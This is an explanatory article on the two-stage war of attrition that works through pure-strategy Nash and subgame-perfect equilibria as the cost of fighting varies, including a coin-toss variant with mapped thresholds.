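# The war of attrition as a two-stage game: finding pure-strategy Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria as payoffs vary

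## The two-stage fight over a prize, and the terms needed to solve it

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the textbook war of attrition, as Stańczak and Struski (2026) describe it in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, two rivals fight over a prize. Each wants the other to concede, each loses something by waiting, and whoever outwaits the other takes the prize. Strikes, price wars and lawsuits often have roughly this shape. In the two-stage version, each rival chooses Fight or Quit, and if both fight, each chooses once more.

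### The rules

The two players choose at the same time whether to fight or quit. If one fights and the other quits, the fighter gets a prize worth v and the quitter gets 0. If both quit, both get 0. In either case, the game ends. If both fight, each loses c and they go on to a second stage with the same rules. If both fight again, the game ends with each player having lost c twice and nobody getting the prize.

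Each player pays a cost c, which is always above zero, only in a stage where both fight. A player who fights while the rival quits pays nothing for that stage. Both players value the prize at v, and both know v and c. There is no discounting, so a dollar in stage 2 counts as much as a dollar in stage 1.

The game can end in seven ways. The dollar amounts below use v = $10 and c = $5, from a classroom exercise in Bonatti's *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, slides for an MIT management course. In the exercise, two student teams wanted the same long presentation slot. Whenever both chose Fight, each paid $5 towards the class breakfast and they played again.

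| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | With v = $10, c = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: 1 fights, 2 quits | v | 0 | 10, 0 |
| Stage 1: 1 quits, 2 fights | 0 | v | 0, 10 |
| Stage 1: both quit | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stage 2: 1 fights, 2 quits | v − c | −c | 5, −5 |
| Stage 2: 1 quits, 2 fights | −c | v − c | −5, 5 |
| Stage 2: both quit | −c | −c | −5, −5 |
| Stage 2: both fight | −2c | −2c | −10, −10 |

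### Where the model came from

The model comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), John Maynard Smith asked how animals settle a contest without injuring each other. He studied "displays", contests that are not settled by physical contact and are won by the animal that continues longer. Each animal picks the largest cost it will accept. The one that picked the larger cost wins the prize, and both bear the smaller cost, because the contest stops when the first animal gives up. In the two-stage game, the winner and loser also bear the same cost, c for every stage in which both fought.

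The phrase "war of attrition" does not appear in the 1974 article. Maynard Smith used it in a 1997 interview with Richard Dawkins, Web of Stories' *Game theory*, where he explained the game as two people competing for $10 by insisting that they want it, at a cost that grows the longer they go on.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, credit Maynard Smith with introducing the game and list price wars and bargaining among its early economic uses. They define a war of attrition by two conditions. A player's payoff from conceding must fall the later the player concedes, and at any given time a player must do better if the rival concedes first. The two-stage game meets both conditions, because a player who concedes to a fighting rival gets 0 in stage 1 and −c in stage 2, and at either stage a player whose rival concedes instead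 gets v more.

Their model lets players quit at any instant, so solving it takes calculus. Teachers usually begin with a two-stage version. Ben Polak set the two-stage game as a homework problem, and *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* (2022), from another course, contains the same problem with credit to him. Reasonable Deviations' *Game Theory* is a set of student notes on Polak's Yale lectures, which are on YouTube. Bonatti's slides move to two periods right after the breakfast exercise.

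The problem becomes interesting with two stages, because players can then make threats about the future and have already spent money when they reach the second stage. The game is still small enough to check by hand, since each player has four possible plans, which makes sixteen pairs, compared with sixty-four in a three-stage game. The solution method starts at the last stage and works back, so it works only if the game has a fixed last stage.

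### Plans and equilibria

A pure strategy is a full plan for the game with no randomising, while a mixed strategy gives the probabilities of fighting and quitting. Two letters describe each pure strategy, the action in stage 1 and then the action in stage 2 if the players get there. For example, FQ means "fight first, and if the other side fought too, quit". The four plans are FF, FQ, QF and QQ, and a pair such as (FF, QQ) lists player 1's plan first.

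QF and QQ look odd because they include an action for stage 2 even though quitting in stage 1 ends the game. The second letter is there because a strategy, as Osborne (2004) defines it in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a chapter of a standard textbook, gives an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne agrees with readers who suspect that "strategy" is the wrong word for this.

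The second letter is there because a decision to quit depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose player 1 quits at once because player 2 plans to fight in both stages. Whether player 2's plan for stage 2 is sensible depends on what player 1 would do there. If player 1 would quit, fighting wins player 2 the $10. If player 1 would fight, fighting costs player 2 another $5, while quitting costs nothing more. So player 1's plans QQ and QF lead to the same play and the same payoffs, but player 2's intention to fight in stage 2 is reasonable against QQ and foolish against QF.

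Game theorists have disagreed about what the letter means for someone who never expects to use it. On one of Osborne's readings, players occasionally make mistakes, so a plan has to cover the case in which a player who meant to quit fights by accident. On another, the letter records what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1 to do. Osborne considers this second reading untenable when players move simultaneously, as they do here. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual account of a strategy does not match the way game theorists use the term, and prefers to see an equilibrium strategy as a plan of action together with the considerations that make it a good one. The equilibria are calculated the same way under every reading.

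A best response is a plan that does at least as well as any other against a given plan of the rival. Against a rival who plays FF, FF gives a payoff of −10, FQ gives −5, and QF and QQ each give 0, so QF and QQ are both best responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only their own plan. (FF, QF) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets $10 in stage 1, the highest possible payoff. Player 2 gets $0 and would lose $5 or $10 by fighting in stage 1, because player 1 always fights.

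Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes an equilibrium from its path, the moves the players actually make. Here the path is that player 1 fights, player 2 quits, and the game ends. The equilibrium also includes what both would have done in stage 2, and that part looks bad, since both plans have F (fight) as their second letter.

### Threats and money already spent

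Game theorists explain what is wrong with it using the idea of a subgame, a part of the game that starts at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far and includes everything that can follow. The two-stage game has only two subgames, the whole game and stage 2 after both players have fought. Player 2's choice within stage 2 does not start another subgame, because player 2 makes it without knowing what player 1 is choosing at the same moment.

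A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of plans that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play ever gets there. Ball (2025), in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium*, a lecture for an MIT course, describes it as a set of strategies optimal at every possible decision point as well as for the game as a whole. (FF, QF) is not subgame-perfect because in stage 2 both players would fight and lose $5, and either could avoid the loss by quitting. (FF, QQ) avoids this problem because player 2 would quit in stage 2 while player 1 fights.

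A credible threat is a planned action that the player would want to carry out if the moment came. In the same example, player 1's plan to fight in stage 2 is credible if the rival would quit there, since fighting would win $10, but not if the rival would fight, since player 1 would then do better to quit. Whether a threat is credible in this game therefore depends on what the other player would do at that point, which is a large part of why the game has more than one solution.

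Backward induction means solving a game from the end towards the start. One first solves stage 2, then uses each player's payoff there as the result of both fighting in stage 1. These are called continuation payoffs, and they leave out costs already paid. If both players expect player 1 to win in stage 2, the continuation payoffs are $10 for player 1 and $0 for player 2. A fight in stage 1 is then worth −5 + 10 = $5 to player 1 and −5 + 0 = −$5 to player 2.

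The analysis of stage 2 can leave out the earlier cost because it is a sunk cost, one that no later choice can recover. If both players have fought once and player 2 is going to fight again, player 1 ends with −$10 by fighting and −$5 by quitting, counting from the start of the game. Counting from the start of stage 2, the payoffs are −$5 and $0. Quitting is better by $5 in both cases. Subtracting the same $5 from every possible result of stage 2 cannot change which action is best, so fighting on "to get the money back" is a mistake.

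Spending money early can still matter. Rasmusen gives an example about lawsuits, based on work by Rosenberg and Shavell. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a plaintiff expects to win $3,000 at a trial that would cost the plaintiff $5,000 in legal fees. The threat to go to trial is not credible, and a defendant who can see this will refuse to settle. If the plaintiff instead pays the lawyer the $5,000 in advance, with no refund, going to trial costs nothing further. It then beats giving up by $3,000, so the threat becomes credible. The payment matters because it removes a future cost. In the two-stage war of attrition, spending c in stage 1 does not remove a future cost, because fighting in stage 2 costs c however much a player has already spent.

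### Letting a payoff vary

So far v has been $10 and c has been $5. Treating c as a continuous parameter means keeping the rules and the prize fixed while letting c take any value in a range, such as $5, $5.01, $9.99 or $12. The payoffs in the table vary continuously with c, but the set of equilibria does not. An equilibrium depends on comparisons, such as whether one plan brings more than another, and the result of a comparison stays the same as c varies until the two sides become equal. A threshold is a value of c at which a player's best response changes. The set of equilibria can change only at thresholds, though it doesn't always change there.

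The jump is easy to see in one of Osborne's examples, which is simpler than the war of attrition. A challenger chooses whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent, the firm already there, gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can give way, which gives the challenger 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which gives the challenger 0 and the incumbent x.

- When x is below 1, the incumbent would give way, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has the challenger entering. The incumbent may announce a fight, but the threat is not credible.
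- When x is exactly 1, the incumbent does equally well either way, and there are two subgame-perfect equilibria, one with entry and one without.
- When x is above 1, the incumbent would fight, and the challenger stays out.

Raising x from 0 to 0.9 does not change who enters, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 reverses the outcome. At the threshold between 0.9 and 1.1, a tie allows extra equilibria, so that case needs separate treatment. Writing "at least" instead of "more than" can make an answer wrong at that point.

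The first comparison in the war of attrition is between quitting at once, which yields 0, and fighting once and then winning, which yields v − c. With a $10 prize, the second option gains a cent when c is $9.99 and loses a cent when c is $10.01. Only the size of c relative to v matters, since counting in cents instead of dollars would multiply every payoff by 100 without changing any comparison. Varying c with v fixed therefore covers the same cases as varying v with c fixed. Bonatti assumes that v is larger than c and says that this makes things easier. In the 2022 assignment, the rules are the same but c is larger than v, and the list of equilibria is longer.

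## Finding the pure-strategy equilibria of the basic game

To compare Bonatti's case, where c is below v, with that of *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution*, where c is above v, we can keep the prize at v = $10 and solve the game with c = $4 and then with c = $12. For each value of c, we first put all sixteen pairs of plans in a table and find the Nash equilibria, then work back from stage 2 to find the subgame-perfect equilibria. The second step is enough to find the subgame-perfect equilibria, but the table makes it easier to see which Nash equilibria are not subgame-perfect, and why.

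### Pass one when a fight costs $4

Osborne calls a table like this the strategic form of a game. It treats each plan as a single choice that a player makes before play begins. The table is enough to find the Nash equilibria, because their definition compares only whole plans.

In twelve of the sixteen cells, at least one plan begins with Q, so the game ends in stage 1 and the second letters don't matter. In these cells, a player who fights while the rival quits gets 10, and everyone else gets 0. In the other four cells, both players fight in stage 1 and pay 4 each, and the result depends on the second letters. For example, if player 1 plays FF and player 2 plays FQ, player 1 pays 4 and then wins 10, for a total of 6, while player 2 ends with −4.

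Player 1's plans are on the left, player 2's are along the top, and player 1's payoff comes first. Bold marks a best response.

| c = 4 | FF | FQ | QF | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FF** | −8, −8 | **6**, −4 | **10**, **0** | **10**, **0** |
| **FQ** | −4, **6** | −4, −4 | **10**, 0 | **10**, 0 |
| **QF** | **0**, **10** | 0, **10** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **QQ** | **0**, **10** | 0, **10** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

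We mark player 1's best responses by comparing the first payoffs in each column. In the FF column these are −8, −4, 0 and 0, so we mark both QF and QQ. In the FQ column, FF is best, with a payoff of 6. In the last two columns, FF and FQ are both best, with a payoff of 10. For player 2, we compare the second payoffs in each row.

A cell with two bold numbers is a Nash equilibrium. The four equilibria are (FF, QF), (FF, QQ) and their mirror images (QF, FF) and (QQ, FF). In each, one player fights and the other quits at once, so neither incurs the cost of fighting.

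None of the four cells in the top left corner, where both players fight in stage 1, is an equilibrium. In each of them, at least one player pays c at least once and doesn't win the prize. That player could have quit at the start and received 0. This argument works for any positive c, so no pure-strategy equilibrium of this game includes a fight. The Incidental Economist's *Analysis of the “War of Attrition” Game* uses the same reasoning for a longer version with a $5 prize and a fee of $0.75 for each round after the first. A player who is going to fold at some point should fold in round 1, since folding later only adds fees.

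This is a little awkward for the theory, because people who play the game do fight. Open Yale Courses' *Subgame perfect equilibrium* (2008), the page for the lecture in which Ben Polak taught the two-stage game, reports long, damaging fights in class over prizes that were small compared with the players' costs. Such fights can occur in mixed-strategy equilibria but not in pure-strategy ones, and Polak argues in the lecture that we should expect long fights even among rational players.

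### Pass one when a fight costs $12

Raising c to 12 changes only the four cells in which both players fight in stage 1.

| c = 12 | FF | FQ | QF | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FF** | −24, −24 | −2, −12 | **10**, **0** | **10**, **0** |
| **FQ** | −12, −2 | −12, −12 | **10**, **0** | **10**, **0** |
| **QF** | **0**, **10** | **0**, **10** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **QQ** | **0**, **10** | **0**, **10** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

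There are now eight Nash equilibria: the four from before, plus (FQ, QF), (FQ, QQ) and their mirror images (QF, FQ) and (QQ, FQ).

In all the new equilibria, the winner plays FQ, planning to fight in stage 1 and quit in stage 2. When c is 4, a rival can beat this plan by playing FF, which costs 4 in stage 1 and wins 10 in stage 2. When c is 12, FF still wins 10 but costs 12, so the rival does better to quit at the start, leaving the prize to the FQ player.

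For general v and c, there are three cases to compare. Against a rival who plays FF, the plans FF, FQ, QF and QQ earn −2c, −c, 0 and 0, so quitting at once is always best. Against a rival who plays QF or QQ, they earn v, v, 0 and 0, so fighting in the first stage is always best. Against a rival who plays FQ, they earn v − c, −c, 0 and 0, so FF is best if c < v and quitting at once is best if c > v. The best replies therefore change only at c = v.

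When c = v, FF earns 0 against FQ, and so do QF and QQ. Quitting at once is therefore still a best response, though no longer the only one, so all eight Nash equilibria remain. The game has four Nash equilibria when c < v and eight when c ≥ v. Bonatti's assumption and the assignment's both exclude c = v.

In the tables, QF and QQ lead to the same payoffs, so if (FF, QF) is a Nash equilibrium then (FF, QQ) is too, and the same holds with FQ in place of FF. Player 1's second letter also goes unused when player 2 quits in stage 1, but it determines what player 2 would get by fighting in stage 1 instead, and so whether quitting is a best response. This is why (FF, QQ) is a Nash equilibrium when c is 4 and (FQ, QQ) is not, even though the play would look the same.

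### Pass two, starting from stage 2

Pass one treats plans as fixed in advance, so it accepts some that a player would abandon on reaching stage 2. Backward induction avoids this by solving stage 2 as a separate game. Alós-Ferrer, an economist who has studied when the method works, traces the idea to Harold Kuhn, who gave the backward procedure in 1953, and Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965.

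When players move one at a time, backward induction starts by finding the best action of whoever moves last. Osborne notes that this doesn't carry over directly to simultaneous moves, because each player's best action depends on what the other is doing at that moment. Instead, we look for a Nash equilibrium of the last stage. The procedure in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare is to find a Nash equilibrium of a subgame, replace the subgame with that equilibrium's payoffs, and repeat with the shorter game that is left.

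Here is stage 2, leaving out the c that both players have already paid.

| Stage 2 | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −c, −c | v, 0 |
| **Quit** | 0, v | 0, 0 |

(F, F) is not an equilibrium because either player would save c by quitting, and (Q, Q) is not one because either would gain v by fighting. That leaves (F, Q), in which player 1 wins, and (Q, F), in which player 2 wins, as the pure equilibria of stage 2 for any positive v and c. (Awarding the prize by coin toss after two fights would change the payoffs at (F, F), and could change the equilibria.) So any difference that c = v makes to the subgame-perfect equilibria must come from stage 1.

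Stage 2 has two solutions, so the rest of the calculation has to be done once for each to avoid missing equilibria. Osborne's general rule for ties in games where players take turns is to trace each combination of best actions in the last subgames back to the start separately. In one of his examples, four such combinations lead to six equilibria, because after one combination the first mover has three equally good options.

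Suppose both players expect player 1 to win stage 2, so the continuation payoffs are 10 and 0. If both fight in stage 1, player 1 gets 10 − c and player 2 gets −c. The table below shows the resulting stage 1 payoffs for c = 4.

| Stage 1, c = 4, player 1 would win stage 2 | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 6, −4 | 10, 0 |
| **Quit** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting gives player 1 either 6 or 10, depending on what player 2 does, while quitting gives 0, so player 1 fights. Player 2 expects this and quits, so the only equilibrium of this table is (F, Q). Combining the two stages gives (FF, QQ), in which player 1 fights in both stages and player 2 quits in both. If both players instead expect player 2 to win stage 2, the same steps give (QQ, FF).

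Those are the only two pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria when c is below v. Bonatti's slides present a general rule based on this result: "if we both know I'm going to win tomorrow, then I win today." But the rule depends on v being greater than c, which Bonatti assumed a few slides earlier.

### Why tomorrow's winner may quit today

Now let c be 12, with player 1 still expected to win stage 2.

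| Stage 1, c = 12, player 1 would win stage 2 | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −2, −12 | 10, 0 |
| **Quit** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If both players fight in stage 1, player 1 would win the $10 in stage 2 at no further cost, because player 2 would quit there. But the stage 1 fight costs player 1 $12, leaving player 1 $2 worse off than quitting. So if player 2 fights in stage 1, player 1 should quit, and if player 1 quits, player 2 should fight. This makes (Q, F) an equilibrium of stage 1.

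(F, Q) is also an equilibrium. If player 1 fights, player 2 can only lose by fighting back, so player 2 quits and player 1 wins $10 at no cost. Fight can be worth choosing even though a fight costs more than the prize, because a player pays that cost only if the other side also fights, and in equilibrium the other side quits.

If both players expect player 1 to win stage 2, there are two subgame-perfect equilibria, (FF, QQ) and (QF, FQ). If they expect player 2 to win it, the equilibria are the mirror images, (QQ, FF) and (FQ, QF). The game therefore has four pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria when c is 12.

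In (QF, FQ), player 1 quits in the first stage and player 2 takes the prize, although player 1 would win a second stage. When c is $12, neither player can gain by deviating. Player 1 would have to pay $12 in the first stage to win $10 in the second. When c is $4, player 1 would gain $6 by fighting in the first stage, so this equilibrium disappears.

The threshold is again c = v. At c = 10, player 1 gets 0 from either fighting or quitting against a rival who fights, so quitting is a best response and all four subgame-perfect equilibria exist.

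This is the pure-strategy part of the answer to the problem from Polak's course that the 2022 assignment reuses. The assignment's solution writes each plan as a pair of actions in brackets, with stage 1 first, and its list includes (QF, FQ), where the first player quits then fights and the second fights then quits. It lists nine subgame-perfect equilibria, five of which involve randomising. It gives very little working for stage 1, so a reader who had learned Bonatti's rule might take (QF, FQ) for a misprint.

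### The equilibria that drop out

At c = 12, pass one found eight Nash equilibria and pass two kept four. At c = 4, pass one found four and pass two kept two. The rest fail because of their second letters. Ohio State University's *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* calls the part of a plan that applies within a subgame a continuation strategy. In the two-stage game, the continuation strategies for stage 2 are the two second letters, which must form a Nash equilibrium of stage 2.

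The table covers the pairs in which player 1 wins. The mirror images behave the same way with the players swapped.

| Pair | Nash equilibrium when | Stage 2 would be | Fault in stage 2 | Subgame-perfect when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (FF, QQ) | any c | Fight, Quit | none | any c |
| (FF, QF) | any c | Fight, Fight | either player would save c by quitting | never |
| (FQ, QF) | c at least v | Quit, Fight | none | c at least v |
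| (FQ, QQ) | c at least v | Quit, Quit | either player would gain v by fighting | never |

At c = $12, as at c = $5, (FF, QF) has both players fighting in stage 2, although either would do better to quit. In (FQ, QQ), both would quit in stage 2 and leave the $10 unclaimed, although either could have had it by fighting. Textbooks often introduce subgame perfection as a way to eliminate empty threats, as in Osborne's market-entry example, but it also eliminates plans like this one, in which nobody makes a threat and players quit when fighting would be better.

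Each faulty pair can be repaired by changing one second letter. In (FF, QF), changing player 2's F to Q gives (FF, QQ), which is an equilibrium of the whole game at any c. Changing player 1's second F to Q gives (FQ, QF). Its stage 2 actions are also an equilibrium of that stage, but at c = 4 player 2 would gain by fighting in stage 1, paying 4 to win 10, so the pair isn't an equilibrium of the whole game. At c = 12 fighting would cost player 2 more than the prize, so the repair works. The two repairs of (FQ, QQ) lead to the same two pairs.

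In all four pairs player 1 fights, player 2 quits, and the payoffs are 10 and 0, so someone watching the game could not tell the pairs apart. In the basic war of attrition with pure strategies, pass two removes half of the equilibria but none of the outcomes, because at least one sound pair of plans remains for each outcome. Subgame perfection can rule out outcomes in other games. In Osborne's entry game, with the incumbent preferring to give way, removing the incumbent's threat also removes the outcome in which the challenger stays out.

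Osborne explains why the fault can never show up in play. If a player's plan is the best available at the start, given the other player's plan, it remains the best available at every point the players actually reach, because otherwise the player could have chosen a better plan to begin with. Bad actions can therefore survive in a Nash equilibrium only at points that nobody reaches, and in the pure-strategy equilibria nobody reaches stage 2.

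Suppose c is 12 and player 2 means to quit in stage 1 but fights by accident. If both players then follow their plans, the four pairs give very different results, which are already in the top left corner of the c = 12 table.

- Under (FF, QQ), player 2 quits in stage 2, and the payoffs are −2 and −12.
- Under (FF, QF), both fight again, and each loses 24.
- Under (FQ, QF), player 1 quits in stage 2, and the payoffs are −12 and −2.
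- Under (FQ, QQ), both quit, each has lost 12, and nobody gets the prize.

Osborne interprets a player's plan as covering what to do after occasional mistakes. This interpretation fits here because, over many plays, the mistakes let everyone learn what would happen at every point in the game. Without mistakes, player 2 could quit in every play and never find out what player 1 would do in stage 2, so there would be no particular reason for player 2's belief about it to be right.

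### Checking a finished answer

A pair of plans is subgame-perfect exactly when, at every stage, including stages the plans never reach, neither player can raise their payoff from that stage onward by changing only their action there while the rest of both plans stays fixed. This is the single-deviation principle, which *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) proves for games in which players move simultaneously at each stage and know everything that happened in earlier stages. The theorem requires that events in the distant future matter little, which is always true of a two-stage game.

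The two-stage game needs four comparisons. Here they are for (QF, FQ) with c = 12.

1. In stage 2, player 1 fights and gets 10. Quitting would give 0.
2. In stage 2, player 2 quits and gets 0. Fighting would give −12.
3. In stage 1, player 1 quits and gets 0. Fighting, and then fighting in stage 2 as planned, would give −12 + 10 = −2.
4. In stage 1, player 2 fights and gets 10. Quitting would give 0.

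No change raises a player's payoff, so the pair passes. With c = 4, the change in the third comparison gives −4 + 10 = 6, which is more than 0, so the pair fails.

The test checks changes to only one action at a time, but a strategy that passes it can't be improved by changing both actions either. Manea's proof shows this by undoing a larger change from its last stage backwards. Take (FF, QQ) with c = 4, and suppose player 2 considers switching from QQ to FF, for a payoff of −8. The test has already shown that fighting in stage 2 is no better than quitting there, so undoing that part of the switch cannot lower the payoff, and here it raises it to −4. The remaining change, in stage 1, is also one the test has covered, and undoing it brings player 2 back to 0. Since each step back is at least as good as the one before, the larger change cannot have been a gain.

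The test saves little work with two stages but much more as stages are added. In a ten-stage version, each player has 1,024 plans, while the test takes twenty comparisons. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes recommend the test mainly for games that can go on forever, where listing every plan is impossible.

The test only works if it checks stage 2 separately, as if the players had already reached it. The pair (FQ, QQ) with c = 4 shows why. Player 1 gets 10 and would get 0 by quitting in stage 1. Player 2 gets 0 and would get −4 by fighting in stage 1 and then quitting as planned. So neither player gains by changing only their stage 1 action, and changing only a stage 2 action doesn't affect payoffs counted from the start, because the game ends in stage 1. The pair would therefore pass a test that only counted payoffs from the start, but it isn't even a Nash equilibrium, since player 2 could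 switch to FF and get 6. Checking stage 2 separately rules the pair out, because both players would quit there and either could gain 10 by fighting.

For the same reason, this test doesn't work for ordinary Nash equilibrium. (FF, QF) fails it but is still a Nash equilibrium. Checking for Nash equilibrium requires comparing each player's plan with all three alternatives, or using the table.

### Common mistakes

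The most common mistake is probably to give outcomes instead of complete plans. The Incidental Economist describes the two pure Nash equilibria of its longer game as "you fight, your opponent folds in round 1" and the reverse. This correctly describes what happens, but it doesn't fully specify the equilibria. In the two-stage game with c = 12, four different Nash equilibria lead to player 1 fighting and player 2 folding, and two of them are subgame-perfect.

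A related mistake is to leave out the stage that nobody reaches and write (FF, Q) because player 2 has already quit. That could mean (FF, QQ) or (FF, QF), and only one of them is subgame-perfect, so a grader can't mark the answer right or wrong. The assignment's solution gives an action for both stages in every plan, including plans that begin with quitting.

Players can mishandle sunk costs by subtracting the stage-1 cost from some stage-2 payoffs and not from others. With c = 12, a player in stage 2 whose rival is about to quit does better to fight, because taking the prize leaves a loss of $2 on the whole game, while quitting leaves a loss of $12. The player might still quit to avoid the $2 loss, wrongly comparing it with a payoff of zero that was available only in stage 1. Bonatti makes a similar point about longer fights, where the period in which a player would break even doesn't affect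 the right strategy.

A student can also count the first-stage cost twice. If the stage-2 payoffs already include the first c and the student subtracts c again when carrying them back to stage 1, fighting today and winning tomorrow appears to be worth v − 2c instead of v − c. This puts the threshold at c = v/2 instead of c = v. With v = 10 and c = 6, the correct value is 4, so the extra equilibria (QF, FQ) and (FQ, QF) do not exist, but the miscounted value of −2 makes them appear to exist. With c = 4, the miscounted value is still positive, so the student gets the right equilibria and may not notice the mistake.

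Finally, people assume that v is larger than c without saying so, because a prize usually seems worth at least one fight. But a student who applies Bonatti's rule about tomorrow's winner to the 2022 assignment will find only two of the four pure subgame-perfect equilibria. It is safer to keep v − c as a symbol in the stage-1 table and split the answer into cases where its sign matters.

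## Mapping the equilibria as the cost of fighting rises

In the basic game, the set of equilibria changes only at c = v, so two worked examples and the case of a tie covered every possibility. Other versions have more thresholds, which are easy to miss by guessing. The following procedure finds them all.

1. Write every payoff as an expression in c.
2. For each plan the rival might use, compare the player's own plans two at a time. Write each comparison as an inequality in c, and find the value of c that makes the two sides equal.
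3. Throw out values that c can't take (here, zero and below) and put the rest in order. They cut the possible costs into intervals.
4. Pick a convenient c inside each interval and solve the game there, first for the Nash equilibria and then for the subgame-perfect ones.
5. Solve the game once more at each boundary.

One value per interval is enough, because no comparison changes direction between two boundaries.

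Step 2 covers every pair of plans, even pairs in which both plans are bad, because leaving those out makes it easy to miss a threshold in the example below.

### A coin toss after two fights

As a worked example, change one rule of the basic game. If both players fight twice, a coin toss now decides who gets the prize. Lawsuits that neither side drops can end a bit like this, with a ruling that neither side can predict. Each player has an even chance of winning v and has paid 2c, so each expects v/2 − 2c. (Assume that players care only about the average, so that an even chance of $12 is worth $6 to them.)

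Let v be $12. QF and QQ always earn the same, so "quit at once" stands for both.

| Rival's plan | Plans compared | Payoffs | Equal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | FF and quit at once | 6 − 2c and 0 | c = 3 |
| FF | FF and FQ | 6 − 2c and −c | c = 6 |
| FF | FQ and quit at once | −c and 0 | c = 0 |
| FQ | FF and quit at once | 12 − c and 0 | c = 12 |
| FQ | FF and FQ | 12 − c and −c | never |
| FQ | FQ and quit at once | −c and 0 | c = 0 |
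| QF or QQ | FF or FQ, and quit at once | 12 and 0 | never |

Since c is above zero, the thresholds for c are $3, $6 and $12, or v/4, v/2 and v for a general prize v. If c stays at $4 and v varies instead, the thresholds are v = $16, $8 and $4.

Ratios help more when a game has several parameters. In Geritz's *exercises 6*, for example, students solve a courtship game followed by a parenting game, with a prize V, a cost C and a discount factor δ, which measures how much a later payoff counts. They must express the results in terms of δ and C/V, so the map is two-dimensional, with curves in place of threshold points.

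### Solving at $2, $4, $8 and $15

The thresholds divide the values of c into four intervals, and c = 2, 4, 8 and 15 each fall in a different one. As in the basic game, a player who fights in stage 1 while the other quits gets 12, and a player who quits in stage 1 gets 0. Only the payoffs in the cells where both players fight in stage 1 depend on c.

| | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
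| FF against FF | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | −10, −10 | −24, −24 |
| FF against FQ | 10, −2 | 8, −4 | 4, −8 | −3, −15 |
| FQ against FQ | −2, −2 | −4, −4 | −8, −8 | −15, −15 |

From these payoffs we get the best responses.

| Rival's plan | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 8 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | FF | QF, QQ | QF, QQ | QF, QQ |
| FQ | FF | FF | FF | QF, QQ |
| QF or QQ | FF, FQ | FF, FQ | FF, FQ | FF, FQ |

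**c = 2.** Quitting at once is never a best response to a rival who fights in stage 1, and FQ is a best response only to a rival who quits at once. (FF, FF) is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also subgame-perfect. In stage 2, a player who fights gets 6 − 2 = 4 if the rival fights and 12 if the rival quits, so both fight. Fighting in stage 1 is then worth −2 + 4 = 2 to each player, which is more than quitting gives. Together the players spend $8 fighting over $12, so each ends up with $2 on average.

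**c = 4.** The best response to FF is now to quit at once, and the Nash equilibria are (FF, QF), (FF, QQ) and their mirror images. The basic game has the same four when c is below v, but a different two of them are subgame-perfect here. In stage 2, a player facing a fighter gets 6 − 4 = 2 by fighting and 0 by quitting, so both would fight. But reaching stage 2 costs each player $4 and is worth only $2, so a fight in stage 1 leaves each with −$2. The subgame-perfect equilibria are therefore (FF, QF) and (QF, FF), in which one player fights, the other quits at once, and both would fight if they reached stage 2. The pair (FF, QQ) is not subgame-perfect because player 2 would give up $2 by quitting in stage 2.

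**c = 8.** The best responses to complete plans are the same as at c = 4, so the four Nash equilibria are too. But if both players fight in stage 2, each now gets 6 − 8 = −2, so in equilibrium one fights and the other quits. If both expect player 1 to win stage 2, a fight in stage 1 is worth −8 + 12 = 4 to player 1 and −8 to player 2, so player 1 fights and player 2 quits. The subgame-perfect equilibria are therefore (FF, QQ) and (QQ, FF), as in the basic game.

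At **c = 15**, FF earns −3 against FQ, so quitting at once is the best response to FQ as well. This adds (FQ, QF), (FQ, QQ) and their mirror images, for eight Nash equilibria in all. Stage 2 works as it did at c = 8. In stage 1, the player who would win stage 2 no longer wants to pay $15 to collect $12, so either player can be the one to quit. The four subgame-perfect equilibria are (FF, QQ), (QF, FQ) and their mirror images.

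### The map

The table lists the pairs in which player 1 does at least as well as player 2. "Each way" means that the mirror images are also equilibria, and the number in brackets is the total, including mirror images.

| Cost c | Pure Nash equilibria | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | (FF, FF) (1) | (FF, FF) (1) |
| exactly 3 | (FF, FF); (FF, QF) and (FF, QQ) each way (5) | (FF, FF); (FF, QF) each way (3) |
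| 3 to 6 | (FF, QF) and (FF, QQ) each way (4) | (FF, QF) each way (2) |
| exactly 6 | (FF, QF) and (FF, QQ) each way (4) | (FF, QF) and (FF, QQ) each way (4) |
| 6 to 12 | (FF, QF) and (FF, QQ) each way (4) | (FF, QQ) each way (2) |
| exactly 12 | (FF, QF), (FF, QQ), (FQ, QF) and (FQ, QQ) each way (8) | (FF, QQ) and (FQ, QF) each way (4) |
| above 12 | (FF, QF), (FF, QQ), (FQ, QF) and (FQ, QQ) each way (8) | (FF, QQ) and (FQ, QF) each way (4) |

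The threshold at c = 6 is easy to miss. At that cost, FF and FQ tie against a rival who plays FF. Each loses $6, while quitting at once loses nothing, so tracking only the best plan in each column would show no change between c = 4 and c = 8. The comparison between FF and FQ matters because those are the only plans left once both players have fought in stage 1.

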